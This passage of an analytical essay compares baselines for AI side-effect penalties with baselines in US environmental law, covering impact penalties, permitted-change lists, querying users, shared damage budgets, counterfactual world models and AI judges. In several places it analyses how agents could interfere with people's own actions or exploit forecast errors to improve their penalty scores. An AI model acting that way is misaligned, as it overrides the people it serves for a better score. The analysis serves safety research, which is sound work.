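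The Supreme Court of California rejected the district's baseline mainly because the permitted maximum didn't match how the refinery operated. In normal operation, a boiler ran at its limit only when at least one of the others was down for maintenance. Under the district's baseline, running all four at their limits at once would have counted as having no environmental effect. The district had compared the project with what could happen instead of what was happening, and the court called such comparisons "illusory". All seven judges agreed that the project needed a full report.

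They left the district to decide how to measure actual emissions, which varied with the season and the supply of crude oil. But they warned against using short-term averages, since a company might temporarily run its plant harder to raise its baseline.

The court relied on earlier decisions that had applied the same rule when actual activity exceeded what the law allowed. In one, an airport had expanded for several years without a required permit, and the baseline for its next expansion was still the airport as it stood. In these cases, what was permitted did not affect the baseline.

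### When an unused permission should count

An agent's access rights resemble the boiler permits. Companies often give an agent full control of a folder because finer settings are tedious to set up. If the baseline is based on that control, the agent has deleted all 100 files in the baseline world, so nothing it actually deletes can count as a loss. The instructions for the current task are a much better guide. SABench uses them to determine what is authorised. Its models have a tool that can cancel a whole series of meetings, but a task may authorise them to cancel only one.

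A sensible rule is to include an unused permission in the baseline only if someone would probably have used it anyway. The folder's owners are allowed to delete their drafts and have already scheduled a job to do so, so that deletion belongs in the baseline. They are also allowed to delete the other 90 files, but nobody plans to. The refinery decision is compatible with this rule because it allows a comparison with predicted conditions when conditions are changing quickly for reasons unrelated to the project. ConocoPhillips would have had a better case if it had shown that it would soon run its boilers harder even without the new diesel. The baseline could also include routine work that somebody has already reviewed, as with the medical waste plant.

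The parallel has limits. The refinery had years of operating records, but a new agent has no past conduct to measure, so the designer has to base the baseline on the task or on what a previous worker did. The legal consequences were also milder than an impact penalty, because the district could still approve the project after a full report, even if it found serious harm. But if a user asks for 20 files to be deleted and an impact penalty deducts points for each one, the designer has partly withdrawn the user's permission.

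The baseline therefore has to include requested actions and any damage they do. Werdegar's answer on vested rights suggests a way to limit that damage, since a right to act didn't excuse anyone from working out the consequences. An agent could change the setting at the owners' request without any penalty, but it would first have to tell them that the change would delete five of their files.

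## Comparing with a fixed standard instead of a counterfactual

A designer can also set fixed limits on the actual world instead of comparing it with a counterfactual one. The designer could decide which parts of the world must stay as they are, or how much damage is tolerable, and check only whether the world is within those limits. For example, someone who wants a swimming pool to stay between 26 and 28 degrees can check its temperature without knowing how warm the water would have been without the heater.

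The strictest version is a hard constraint, which the agent may not break for any reward:

maximise Σ r(sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ C for every t

C is the set of acceptable states. The formula doesn't require predicting a baseline state s′. It also has no β, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much task reward a vase is worth.

Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid. But nobody can foresee everything the agent might damage, such as a vase in its path, and a general ban on irreversible change would also forbid changes the task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

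A list of permitted changes, like the ones SABench uses, deals with both problems in the kitchen. The eggs are on the list and the vase isn't, so the vase is safe even though nobody thought of it. A forgotten entry makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous. But the list has to be long. A robot that crosses a room changes its own position and its battery charge, and if either is missing from the list, the robot can't move. An entry can also be too broad. For example, "eggs may break" would let the robot smash the whole box for a two-egg omelette. Krakovna and colleagues think methods based on features chosen in advance can be good enough for a narrow range of environments, but often need too much human input to suit complex ones.

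A limit can also apply to what the agent is able to do. Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot didn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. They consider penalising empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent's actions control its future surroundings, but find it a poor guide to damage. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent could also lower its empowerment by smashing a vase, since it could not then smash it later.

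### Asking which changes are allowed

The agent can help write the list. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the world into free features, which the agent may change, locked features, which it may not, and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user tells it otherwise.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route would dirty a clean carpet. The other routes go through a closed door, and the robot must either move one of two boxes or go the longer way around them. It doesn't know whether the user cares about the carpet, the door or the boxes.

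Asking about everything would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plans. It finds the best plan assuming that every unknown feature is free, and this plan crosses the carpet. It then treats the carpet as locked and plans again, and continues with other combinations. None of these plans involves a third box or another door, so the robot never asks about them.

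If the robot may ask only one question, covering at most k features, it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret:

MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

Here C is the set of features the user would allow the robot to change, and u(Q, C) is the value of the best safe plan after the robot has asked about the features in Q. The maximum is over every possible C and every other question Q′ of the same size. Suppose the robot can ask about one feature, and that crossing the carpet would save 6 minutes while moving a box would save 2. If it asks about the box, the user might refuse when they would have allowed the carpet, and the robot would lose 6 minutes. If it asks about the carpet, it can lose at most 2 minutes, so it chooses that question.

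Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 small gridworlds, each with ten carpets in random places. Like an exhaustive search, it found the question with the smallest maximum regret, but it took less time. A simpler method that built its question greedily often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets.

They also suggest a category of features that the agent may change as long as it restores them by the end. This would suit the front door, which the stepwise baseline gave the agent no reason to close on the way to the shop. But a robot that closes the door only when it gets home would meet this standard even if the wind had already broken the vase, so the vase needs its own entry on the list.

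Sometimes every plan changes something that the user wants left alone. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the agent therefore asks the user about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. This is an advantage over an impact penalty, under which an agent with no safe plan would still go ahead if the reward were high enough.

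### Learning what people value

A more ambitious approach is to have the agent learn what people care about. Amodei and colleagues point out that side effects matter because they harm other people's interests, so an agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They suggest training the side-effect part of the reward across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Lindner and colleagues describe a method by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein in which the agent learns a separate penalty for harmful side effects, then minimizes it while staying close to the best plan for its task. This limits how much worse the agent does at its task, but it doesn't limit the harm if every plan that does the task well is harmful.

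Krakovna and colleagues question how well an agent can learn such a reward from human oversight. They also note that an agent uncertain about its objective tends to avoid unfamiliar situations, including beneficial ones. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the agent a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, but the agent would still need a baseline from which to count the changes.

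### Keeping other people within the limit

A standard for the state of the world applies no matter who changes that state. For example, the designer of the agent in the shared folder could set a minimum number of files instead of a baseline.

| What the agent does after hour 1 | Files at hour 3 | Minimum of 85 | Minimum of 90 | Minimum of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85 | Met | Broken | Broken |
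| Reverses its own setting | 90 | Met | Met | Broken |
| Cancels the scheduled job | 95 | Met | Met | Met |
| Does both | 100 | Met | Met | Met |

With a minimum of 85, the agent has no reason to repair its mistake, and with a minimum of 95, it has to interfere with the owners' job. A minimum of 90 rules out the unrepaired damage and allows the result the owners want, but the agent can also meet it by cancelling their job. To choose 90, the designer has to know that the owners plan to delete 10 drafts, so the standard still depends on a forecast.

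Naming the files works better. If the 90 files that the owners want are locked and the drafts are free, the agent has to reverse its setting and gains nothing by cancelling the job. But if an owner then decides to delete one of the 90, the agent can keep to its standard only by stopping the owner. The future-tasks agent took the sushi for much the same reason when Krakovna and colleagues left out its baseline. Zhang and colleagues' robot doesn't have this problem, because nothing else changes the carpets. But its locked features must keep the values they had at the start, so each one is in effect a small starting-state baseline.

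To limit only the changes that the agent causes, the designer still needs a counterfactual. Deciding whether the agent's setting caused the loss of the 5 files means asking whether the files would have survived without that setting.

### Ambient air standards

An ambient air quality standard limits how much of a pollutant the outdoor air may contain, whatever its source. *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (Stensvaag, 2005) describes the national standards set by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which at the time numbered 13 and covered six pollutants. In theory no outdoor place could exceed them, but more than 125 million Americans lived in areas that did. An official can check whether a place meets a standard by measuring the air, and doesn't need to estimate how clean it would be if a particular factory weren't there.

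A national limit on air pollution does not protect places that are much cleaner than it requires. Factories could move to a town with clean air and pollute it until it only just met the limit. According to Stensvaag, the EPA ignored this possibility until environmentalists won *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* in the early 1970s. In 1977 Congress added a programme called prevention of significant deterioration to the Clean Air Act.

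### Baseline, increment and ceiling

The programme gives each clean area its own limit, made up of a baseline concentration and a permitted rise called the increment. *Increments and ceilings*, a section of the Act, requires states to enforce the permitted rise as well as an absolute maximum, so the ceiling is whichever is lower:

ceiling = min(baseline + increment, national standard)

Stensvaag's example uses particles up to 10 micrometres across, for which the national annual standard was then 50 micrograms per cubic metre. In most clean areas the increment was 17, so an area that started at 20 had a ceiling of 37. In a large national park the increment was 4, so the ceiling for the same starting level would have been 24. An area that started at 40 could rise by only 10, because the national standard capped it at 50. The EPA has since added increments for finer particles in *Prevention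 of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers*.

The baseline is generally the concentration when a company submits the first complete permit application affecting the area. The EPA tried to set the baseline date at 7 August 1977 for the whole country, but a federal appeals court held in *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* that the statute didn't allow this. The date matters because pollution from a small workshop built before then is part of the baseline, while pollution from one built later uses up the increment. An error in the baseline also carries over into the ceiling, so if the true level is 20 but officials record 30, pollution can rise by 27 units instead of 17.

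### Three factories and ten units

Suppose an area starts at 40, which leaves room for 10 units, and three factories apply one after another.

| Factory | Units requested | Units available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 10 | Approved, 6 left |
| Second | 4 | 6 | Approved, 2 left |
| Third | 3 | 2 | Refused unless it cuts its request to 2 |

If officials had compared each factory only with a world without it and approved any rise below 5, all three would have passed and the air would have reached 51. The shared limit prevents this, and no one has to decide which factory is to blame for the total.

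The third factory loses because it came last, although it is the cleanest of the three. If it had applied first, one of the others would have been 1 unit short. In practice, such an applicant can install better controls, choose another site or persuade an existing plant to cut its emissions. Officials may also hold back part of the increment for later, but they don't always. Stensvaag mentions that the EPA approved looser limits for a fibreglass plant, although it expected the plant to use 23.5 of the 30 units in the area's daily increment.

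A limit of this kind can easily become an entitlement, because the limit alone gives the first factory no reason to use 2 units if it may use 4. The Act deals with this through a separate rule that requires a major new plant to install the best available pollution controls as well as stay within the increment, according to EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration Basic Information*. The programme does not stop sources from increasing their emissions, according to the same page.

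The increment also doesn't apply to places that already exceed the national standard for a pollutant. Another programme covers them and sets deadlines for cleaning up the air. An agent would need a similar second rule for cases where its standard is already broken. If a folder must hold at least 90 files but has only 80, and the agent can't restore any, the folder will fail the standard whatever the agent does. The standard then gives the agent no reason to avoid deleting more.

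### Who has used what

The second part of Stensvaag's study, *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act* (2006), found that officials rarely measured the baseline, although in principle they could subtract it from a yearly measurement of the air. Instead, the EPA listed the sources that counted against the increment and used a computer model to estimate how much pollution each added. In Stensvaag's illustration, an old factory with newly relaxed limits adds 2 units, a new plant adds 7 and scattered small sources add 3, so 12 of the increment's 17 units are used up.

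The EPA had good reasons for using models. Nobody can measure pollution from a factory that doesn't exist yet, and a monitor can't separate pollution that counts against the increment from pollution that doesn't. States may exempt pollution from some sources, such as temporary construction or new plants in another country. If pollution rises from 20 to 30 units and exempt sources account for 6 units of the increase, only 4 count against the increment. The exemptions therefore require regulators to attribute pollution to its sources, which a measured limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

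Stensvaag objected that the EPA was using models to check the predictions of other models, and found no recorded local ceilings in almost 30 years of federal notices. An applicant whose rough model predicted a violation could try again with a more refined one. Stensvaag suggested that a company with a permit could fairly rely on the forecast that supported it, but that the next applicant should have to use measurements of the actual air. That seems right, and measurement matters even more for an agent, which might otherwise estimate its own use of an allowance.

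### An allowance for agents

Amodei and colleagues briefly mention giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. A version based on the Clean Air Act would give one budget to all the agents working in the same place:

maximise Σ(rᵢ − β·dᵢ), subject to d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ B

Here rᵢ is agent i's task reward, dᵢ is the damage it has caused and B is the shared allowance. The penalty β plays the same role as the rule on pollution controls. Without the penalty, an agent could delete nine files to save a second if the allowance were large enough. An agent that needs more than the remaining allowance would have to find another method or ask a person.

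File losses should be easier to attribute than air pollution. Smoke from two chimneys mixes, but a shared folder can record which account deleted each file, so most losses can be attributed without a model. The setting changed at hour 1 is an exception, because the log would show a different program deleting the files at hour 3. The designer would still need a baseline to decide whether those 5 files count against the agent.

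The more serious difference is that air recovers and deleted files don't. A factory uses its share of the increment only while it operates, so closing it can make room for another. But agents with an allowance of 10 files a month could empty a folder of 100 in ten months without breaking the rule. For permanent damage, one allowance would have to cover the folder's whole lifetime, and the designer would need to hold some of it back so that the first few agents couldn't use it all on trivial tasks.

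## Whether the undisturbed world can be known

A designer can record the starting state but has to predict an inaction baseline, because nobody will ever observe the world it describes. The gridworld experiments mostly avoided this difficulty by giving the agents a perfect model, and the proof that the future-tasks method never rewards interference assumes a deterministic world. So these results show how each baseline performs when the prediction is right.

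A wrong forecast can cancel the advantage of the initial inaction baseline. If the forecast for the shared folder omits the owners' scheduled job, the baseline stays at 100 files, and the agent has the same incentive to interfere as under the starting-state baseline. If the forecast wrongly includes the owners deleting the 5 files that the agent's setting will delete, the agent isn't penalised for losing them, much as an inflated forecast of deforestation makes a forest protection project look more effective than it is.

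### What chance does to the comparison

Even a perfect model of the odds can give the agent bad incentives. Take the visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten. Suppose the designer simulates the room once without the agent and deducts a point if the vase breaks in the simulation or in reality, but not both. If the agent does nothing, the two outcomes still differ 18% of the time, because the visitor may knock over the vase in only one of them. If the agent keeps the visitor away from the vase, they differ only 10% of the time, so the agent scores better on average by interfering.

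The designer can correct this in two ways. One is to hold random events fixed, so that the visitor stumbles in both worlds or in neither. The other is to compare probabilities instead of single histories, as Armstrong and Levinstein did in their early proposal. The table gives the average penalty under each method.

| What the agent does | Separate random events | Same random events | Probabilities compared |
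|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the visitor away | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeps the visitor away, but breaks the vase itself one time in ten | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

Both corrections remove the reason to interfere. But comparing probabilities misses the agent in the last row, which replaces the visitor's accidents with its own. It would also miss the difference between the two treatments that Richens and colleagues describe, which have the same survival rate even though only one kills patients.

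Probabilities also take many runs to estimate. A designer would need nearly 4,000 runs with the agent and as many without it to tell a 12% chance of breakage from a 10% chance by the usual statistical standards. The designer would need far fewer if each pair of runs had the same random events, because any difference between the two runs would then come from the agent.

Holding events fixed across both worlds is difficult because the effects of small changes spread. A robot that crosses a lobby may delay a visitor by a second, so that she misses the lift and meets a different colleague. After a week, the office's meetings, emails and accidents may differ in many ways from those in the world without the robot. Making the visitor equally clumsy in both worlds doesn't help if she now walks past the vase at a different moment. Comparing probabilities works better, because a second's delay hardly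 changes anyone's chance of an accident as estimated beforehand.

Fixed events are therefore better suited to short comparisons than to long ones, where probabilities work better. This favours the stepwise baseline in practice, because its two worlds separate only at the latest action. However, adding long inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects gives the worlds time to diverge again.

### Learning to predict what would have happened

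Predicting how an action changed things may be easier than predicting the whole world. An ordinary world model is a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, study counterfactual world models, which also take in what actually happened and predict how it would have differed under another action. They describe each step as:

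xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, aᵢ, uᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the state, aᵢ is the action and uᵢ is everything else that affects the outcome, including luck. In the simplest case, one works out uᵢ from the observed outcome, then recalculates the outcome with the other action.

In their first experiment, the agent is given a target between −10 and 10 and picks a number in the same range. Random noise is added to the pick, and the agent scores more the closer the sum is to the target. Suppose the agent picks 3 and the sum is 8. The noise must have been 5, so a pick of 4 would have given 9. A counterfactual model only has to learn this arithmetic, whereas an ordinary model has to learn how the noise varies. As Kim and colleagues increased the noise, counterfactual models became easier to learn than ordinary ones.

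In a second game, several agents share one score, so an ordinary model has to predict what all the others will do. A counterfactual model can start from the score the agents actually produced and change only its own agent's part. It remained easier to learn than the ordinary model, even with many agents. A shared folder is similar in that the log already contains what colleagues did. But colleagues often respond to what an agent does to their files, while the other agents in the game can't respond to a changed choice within the same round.

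The tests in both games used pairs of runs with identical noise, which are rarely available outside a simulator. For a third test, Kim and colleagues trained a model on ordinary recordings of Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a dinosaur avoids cacti and birds. They then adapted it to infer the noise behind a recorded step and replay that step with a different action. When it replaced standing with jumping, it mostly kept the obstacles where they had been, with a pixel error of 2.34 against 9.57 for the ordinary model. Agents that learned from the counterfactual predictions hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, against 7.9% for agents that learned from ordinary predictions, although the second figure varied widely between training runs.

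These models could supply the baseline for a penalty that the designer calculates after each action, when the outcome is known. Delayed effects would still need a forecast. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error in a predicted score rises in proportion to the number of steps still to come. An initial inaction baseline for an agent that has run for a year would need a very long chain of predictions.

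A harder problem is that different accounts of cause and effect can fit the same data. Suppose the vase breaks in 10% of runs whether or not a robot crosses the room. The robot may make no difference, or it may startle some careful visitors into breaking the vase and slow down an equal number of clumsy ones who would otherwise have broken it. The records look the same in both cases because nobody can observe the same run with and without the robot. Kim and colleagues prove that the choice between such accounts doesn't bias their training method, which uses counterfactuals to work out how much an action improved the score. The choice matters much more for an impact penalty, because the robot caused no breakages in the first account and some in the second.

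A learned model may also miss the agent's effect entirely. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this counterfactual collapse: the model predicts believable futures but doesn't distinguish actions with different consequences. In one of their tests, a robot arm pushes an object that may be hidden behind a screen. Two pushes can produce nearly the same picture while leaving the object in different places. If an impact penalty used such a model, the predicted worlds with and without the push would look alike, and the penalty would be close to zero whatever happened behind the screen.

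Zhou and Zhang measure this with a score that is 0.5 if the model separates different outcomes no better than chance, and 1 if it separates them perfectly. Five existing kinds of model scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on the hidden-object test. Training a model to keep different outcomes apart raised the score to 0.84, and the robot's success rate rose from 65.1% with the best of the other models to 74.6%. But this training used labels from the simulator's hidden state, such as the object's actual location. Outside a simulator, someone has to choose which outcomes to label, and any damage they haven't thought of could still go unnoticed.

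### Asking an AI judge instead

An evaluator might avoid the forecast by giving an AI judge the user's request and a full record of the run, and asking whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,373 computer tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the instructions within a pair produced runs that looked competent but didn't match the request.

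The annotators sorted these mismatches into three types. In a critical mistake, the system misses the main goal. In a bad side effect, it achieves the goal but also takes an unrequested action that creates a cost or a risk. In a misunderstanding, it misreads a detail but causes no outside harm. A judge got credit for recognising a mismatch only if it rejected the run and named the right type.

| Judge | Critical mistakes recognised | Side effects recognised | Misunderstandings recognised |
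|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7% | 24.1% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 12.1% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5% | 7.3% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 60.4% | 5.6% | 74.3% |

GPT-5.5 had the best result on side effects of the ten judges in this comparison, and two others identified none. GPT-5.5 failed to label three-quarters of the runs with side effects correctly, but it probably rejected many of them under another label, since it rejected 90% of all mismatched runs in the harder part of the benchmark. For training an agent, a rejection may be enough, since the agent loses its reward whichever label the judge gives. A designer who wants to set a separate weight on side effects also needs the right label.

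GPT-5.5 judged strictly, but it also failed to accept 28% of the correct runs in the same set, so an agent trained on its verdicts would often lose reward for work that somebody had asked for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted more of the correct runs but also more of the faulty ones, including one that posted a project update to an all-staff channel instead of the one named in the request.

Newer models have since come out and may do better. The percentages could also differ for mistakes that agents make by themselves, because the runs were human demonstrations with deliberately mismatched instructions. Still, the judges recognised side effects far less often than other errors, even though they had the whole record and didn't have to predict anything. Using a judge instead of a forecast therefore avoids forecasting errors, but the judge may fail to recognise side effects.

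### Measurements that agencies left until later

American courts have dealt with a simpler problem, in which an agency could have measured the environment before a project but didn't. In *Half Moon Bay Fishermans' Marketing Association v. Carlucci* (1988), fishermen tried to stop the Army Corps of Engineers and the Port of Oakland from dumping 500,000 cubic yards of harbour mud at sea. The Corps' final environmental report contained no measurements of the currents, chemistry or marine life around the dump site, no description of baseline conditions and no monitoring plan. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained that once dumping began, the earlier environment would be gone and nobody could work out what the dumping had changed.

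The fishermen still lost. The Environmental Protection Agency had agreed to the site on condition that the Corps dump only clean mud and monitor the effects. The Corps then stated in its final decision that it had carried out a baseline survey. This came after the report but before any dumping, and the court accepted it. The survey results weren't in the court record, so the judges relied on the Corps' word that they existed. A state appeals court later refused to let the port resume dumping without the approval of California's Coastal Commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988).

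The same federal court, the Ninth Circuit, was stricter in *Northern Plains Resource Council v. Surface Transportation Board* (2011). The Board, which licenses new railways, had approved the last part of a planned 130-mile coal line in Montana. It hadn't established whether vibration would harm endangered pallid sturgeon at a nearby hatchery. For sage grouse, a ground-nesting bird, it had counted only the acres of possible habitat within a 200-foot strip, and it admitted that it didn't know where the birds gathered to breed along part of the route. No one had searched the ground for protected plants. The Board had put off these surveys until after approval and listed them among the measures for reducing harm.

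The Ninth Circuit held that this was too late and sent the case back to the Board. The court reasoned that a plan to reduce harm assumes the project has been approved, and that officials can't weigh a harm whose extent they don't know. The public also loses the chance to comment on the data. The Board blamed rough terrain and private land, but it had no evidence that it had asked any landowner for access, and it didn't explain why the terrain would be easier after approval.

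Some of the grouse surveys were due before construction, so they would have recorded the undisturbed state. Researchers could have used them later to measure what the railway had changed, but the surveys couldn't inform the decision to build it. An agent likewise needs a baseline both to measure its effects and to decide what to do. A snapshot of the folder taken just before the agent's first action is enough to calculate a penalty afterwards. To avoid the damage, though, the agent has to find out which files other people use before it chooses a plan.

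Stating a baseline isn't enough if its figures are poor. In *Great Basin Resource Watch v. BLM* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that the Bureau of Land Management had used unreasonable baseline levels for certain air pollutants when it approved a molybdenum mine in Nevada. It ordered the lower court to cancel the approval and return the matter to the bureau. A designer makes a similar choice by filling a gap in the baseline with a convenient assumption, such as that nobody else will edit the folder while the agent is working.

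The cases help less with the part of the baseline that nobody can measure. A biologist can count grouse before the railway is built, but not the grouse that would live there twenty years later without it. Courts normally ask only whether the agency had reasonable grounds for its forecast. Forecast errors matter more in an impact penalty, because training can exploit any error that raises the agent's score.

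Even a careful measurement goes out of date. For much of the route in Montana, the Board relied on aerial surveys from 1985, 1992 and 1997, so the newest was ten years old when the Board approved the line. It argued that the land was substantially the same, but the Ninth Circuit found no studies in the record to support this, and added that unchanged land wouldn't show that the animals living on it were unchanged. An agent's snapshot can go out of date much faster, since people may rearrange a busy folder several times after they approve a task and before the agent starts it.

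## Whether the baseline should move as the world changes

A designer can keep the baseline current by taking a new snapshot before each task. But the new snapshot includes any damage the agent has done since the last one, so that damage no longer counts as a side effect. Biologists call this problem a shifting baseline.

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly introduced the idea in a 1995 article on how his colleagues judged changes in fish stocks. He later explained in The Solutions Journal that each generation measures change from the world it first saw and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations, which he called a form of collective amnesia. He also cited later articles showing that lost knowledge of the past may have led people to accept other losses, such as declines in biodiversity. People can also accept losses they remember, so forgetting may not be the cause. If an agent's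 penalty restarts from a new snapshot, it stops counting earlier losses even if everyone remembers them.

### Two per cent at a time

Suppose a reviewer objects only if a task removes more than 5% of the files that were in a folder when the task began. If an agent removes 2% of the remaining files in each task, the reviewer never objects, but after n tasks the share of the original files left is 0.98ⁿ.

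| Tasks completed | Files left | Loss in the latest task | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 941 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 817 | 2% | 18% |
| 34 | 503 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 364 | 2% | 64% |

After 50 tasks, only 36% of the files are left, and the reviewer has never had a reason to object. If the reviewer had kept comparing against the first snapshot, the third task would have exceeded the limit. An agent that deleted the full 5% allowed on every task would leave 77 files.

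An impact penalty usually has no such threshold, so restarting the baseline does less harm there. If each lost file costs one point, the agent loses 636 points over the 50 tasks, the same as in a single comparison with the first snapshot. But the penalty per task falls from 20 points at the start to about 7 at the end, even though people can probably spare the last few hundred files less easily than the first few hundred. With a fixed baseline, the designer could make the penalty rise faster as the total loss grows. That isn't possible if the baseline restarts with every task, because each comparison then measures only the loss from that task.

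### Relicensing an old dam

American courts have disagreed for decades about whether a new review of an existing dam should use the already damaged river as its baseline. Non-federal hydropower dams need a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). When the licence runs out, the owner applies for another, and FERC has to review the dam's effects again. By then the dam may have been there longer than most people can remember.

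One dispute concerned two hydropower projects on the McKenzie River in Oregon, Walterville (1911) and Leaburg (1930). CP&DR's *NEPA* reports that FERC renewed both licences in 1997 and that environmental groups and the Interior Department challenged the decision. FERC's staff had compared the owner's proposal with five alternatives, including shutting the projects down. According to the opinion, *Am. Rivers v. Fed. Energy Regulatory Comm*, they defined "no action" as running the existing projects under their original licences. The challengers objected that this ignored the harm the dams were still doing.

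In 1999, the Ninth Circuit ruled that FERC didn't have to use the river before the dams as its baseline and could treat continued operation as the no-action alternative, according to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *American Rivers v. FERC (II)* (1999). According to a Bureau of Land Management summary, FERC didn't have to gather information to recreate the environment of fifty years earlier, but it still had to evaluate the effects on natural resources before licensing. The challengers did win on fish passages, which FERC could not refuse once the Interior Department had required them.

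The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a similar result in 2000. A dam in Maine had cut off the water to one branch of the Penobscot River. One alternative FERC studied, based on the Interior Department's recommendations, would have sent at least 350 to 500 cubic feet per second down the branch. FERC used the existing licence terms as its baseline (D.C. Circuit, 2000), and the court accepted this, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Conservation Law Found. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Comm'n* (2000). Leaving the branch without water has no effect when measured from that baseline.

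Eighteen years later the same court was much stricter. In *American Rivers v. FERC* (Millett and Sentelle, 2018), it reviewed a new 30-year licence for seven dams that the Alabama Power Company runs on the Coosa River, the oldest of which date from the 1920s. Before FERC issued the licence, the Fish and Wildlife Service had to advise whether the licence would jeopardise any protected species. The service acknowledged that the dams had changed the river forever and had probably helped to drive several species extinct. But it said it could not take these historic impacts into account, and concluded that the new licence would not jeopardise any protected species.

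The Interior Department defended this by pointing out that the animals had been living in degraded conditions since at least 1964, and that the new licence would improve matters by guaranteeing a minimum flow in one stretch of river for the first time. Millett and Sentelle rejected the argument. The service's own report described continuing harm, such as silt building up on the riverbed and changes in the water's chemistry. Even if the service counted this harm as part of the baseline, it still had to consider how the harm would affect the remaining species.

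The service had also predicted that the project could kill or harm up to 100% of several mussel and snail species in certain stretches, but did not explain how that was compatible with a finding of no jeopardy. It promised to reopen the review if the harm exceeded the predicted amount, though the government's lawyers conceded at the hearing that the harm could not exceed 100%.

FERC's separate review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) had the same fault. FERC accepted that the turbines might kill as many as 1.3 million fish a year, but found no significant effect. The judges held that FERC had not sufficiently considered how decades of past damage would combine with thirty more years of operation, and they cancelled the licence.

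The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) was surprised that the decision didn't mention either of the earlier rulings, on which FERC had relied. The decision is partly compatible with them. The earlier rulings were about which alternatives FERC had to compare, and an agency can treat a dam as already there while still counting the fish that its turbines will kill next year. But the Coosa decision also covers NEPA, so some conflict remains. The later decision is more convincing on the merits. A river that has lost most of its mussels can withstand less further harm than a healthy one, so the reviewers needed to know the river's condition even if nobody could restore it.

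### The Columbia River's reference operation

The D.C. Circuit drew much of its reasoning about the baseline from the Ninth Circuit's *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). Young salmon and steelhead must pass a series of federal dams on the Snake and Columbia rivers to reach the Pacific, and many die on the way. In 2000 the National Marine Fisheries Service advised that running the dams as proposed would jeopardise eight protected species. It thought hatchery and habitat projects elsewhere could make up for this, but a lower court found those projects too uncertain. In 2004 the service changed its method and found no jeopardy to any of the 13 protected species in the area, though it pointed to no improvement in the fish's condition or the dams' effects.

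The service's new method compared the proposed operation of the dams with a "reference operation", a hypothetical way of running the existing dams that would be best for the fish. The service also decided that the operators had no choice about some of what they did for irrigation, flood control and power, and left this out of the action under review. It would consider how close the fish already were to extinction only if the difference between the two operations was appreciable.

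A comparison with the best possible operation leaves out every death that the best possible operation would also cause, so it is less strict than it may seem. A judge gave an example later in the same litigation. Suppose there are 1,100 fish, the usual operation kills 1,000, and the operators propose changes that would reduce this to 900. Suppose also that the best possible operation would kill 880. If we ignore any deaths that the dams cause just by being there, the results are as follows.

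| Baseline | Deaths in the baseline | What the proposal appears to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dams standing but not operating | 0 | Kill 900 fish |
| Best possible operation | 880 | Kill 20 fish |
| Usual operation | 1,000 | Save 100 fish |

In every row, 200 fish survive.

The Ninth Circuit rejected the reference operation. Congress had told the operators to pursue broad goals such as flood control, but had mostly left them to decide how, so those decisions belonged in the review. The service admitted that it had adopted the reference operation to avoid working out exactly how much choice the operators had.

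The court also objected to considering the fishes' condition only after a project had failed the first comparison. If each project is allowed to make things slightly worse than the last, a species can disappear without any single project being to blame. The court called this a "slow slide into oblivion" and wrote that the service's method in effect counted dead fish as alive.

The ruling still left the existence of the dams in the baseline, so agencies did not have to compare their actions with a wild river. An agency could also approve an action that reduced the danger to a species without removing it. It could not push a species from a precarious state into likely extinction, or do additional harm to one already in jeopardy. The baseline therefore determined which harms were attributed to the action, and how much further harm was acceptable depended on the species' condition.

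The dispute is still going on. In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2026), Judge Simon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon found that the service had probably repeated its mistake in a 2020 opinion. This time the service used no reference operation. It concentrated on the proposed changes to how the dams were run, which implicitly put the rest of the operation into the baseline. It repeated a stock sentence about activities outside the operators' control but never identified those activities. Simon granted part of the injunction that the environmental groups and the state of Oregon had requested. *Endangered Species Act Evolving?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the case was on appeal by April 2026.

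### Redefining the environmental baseline

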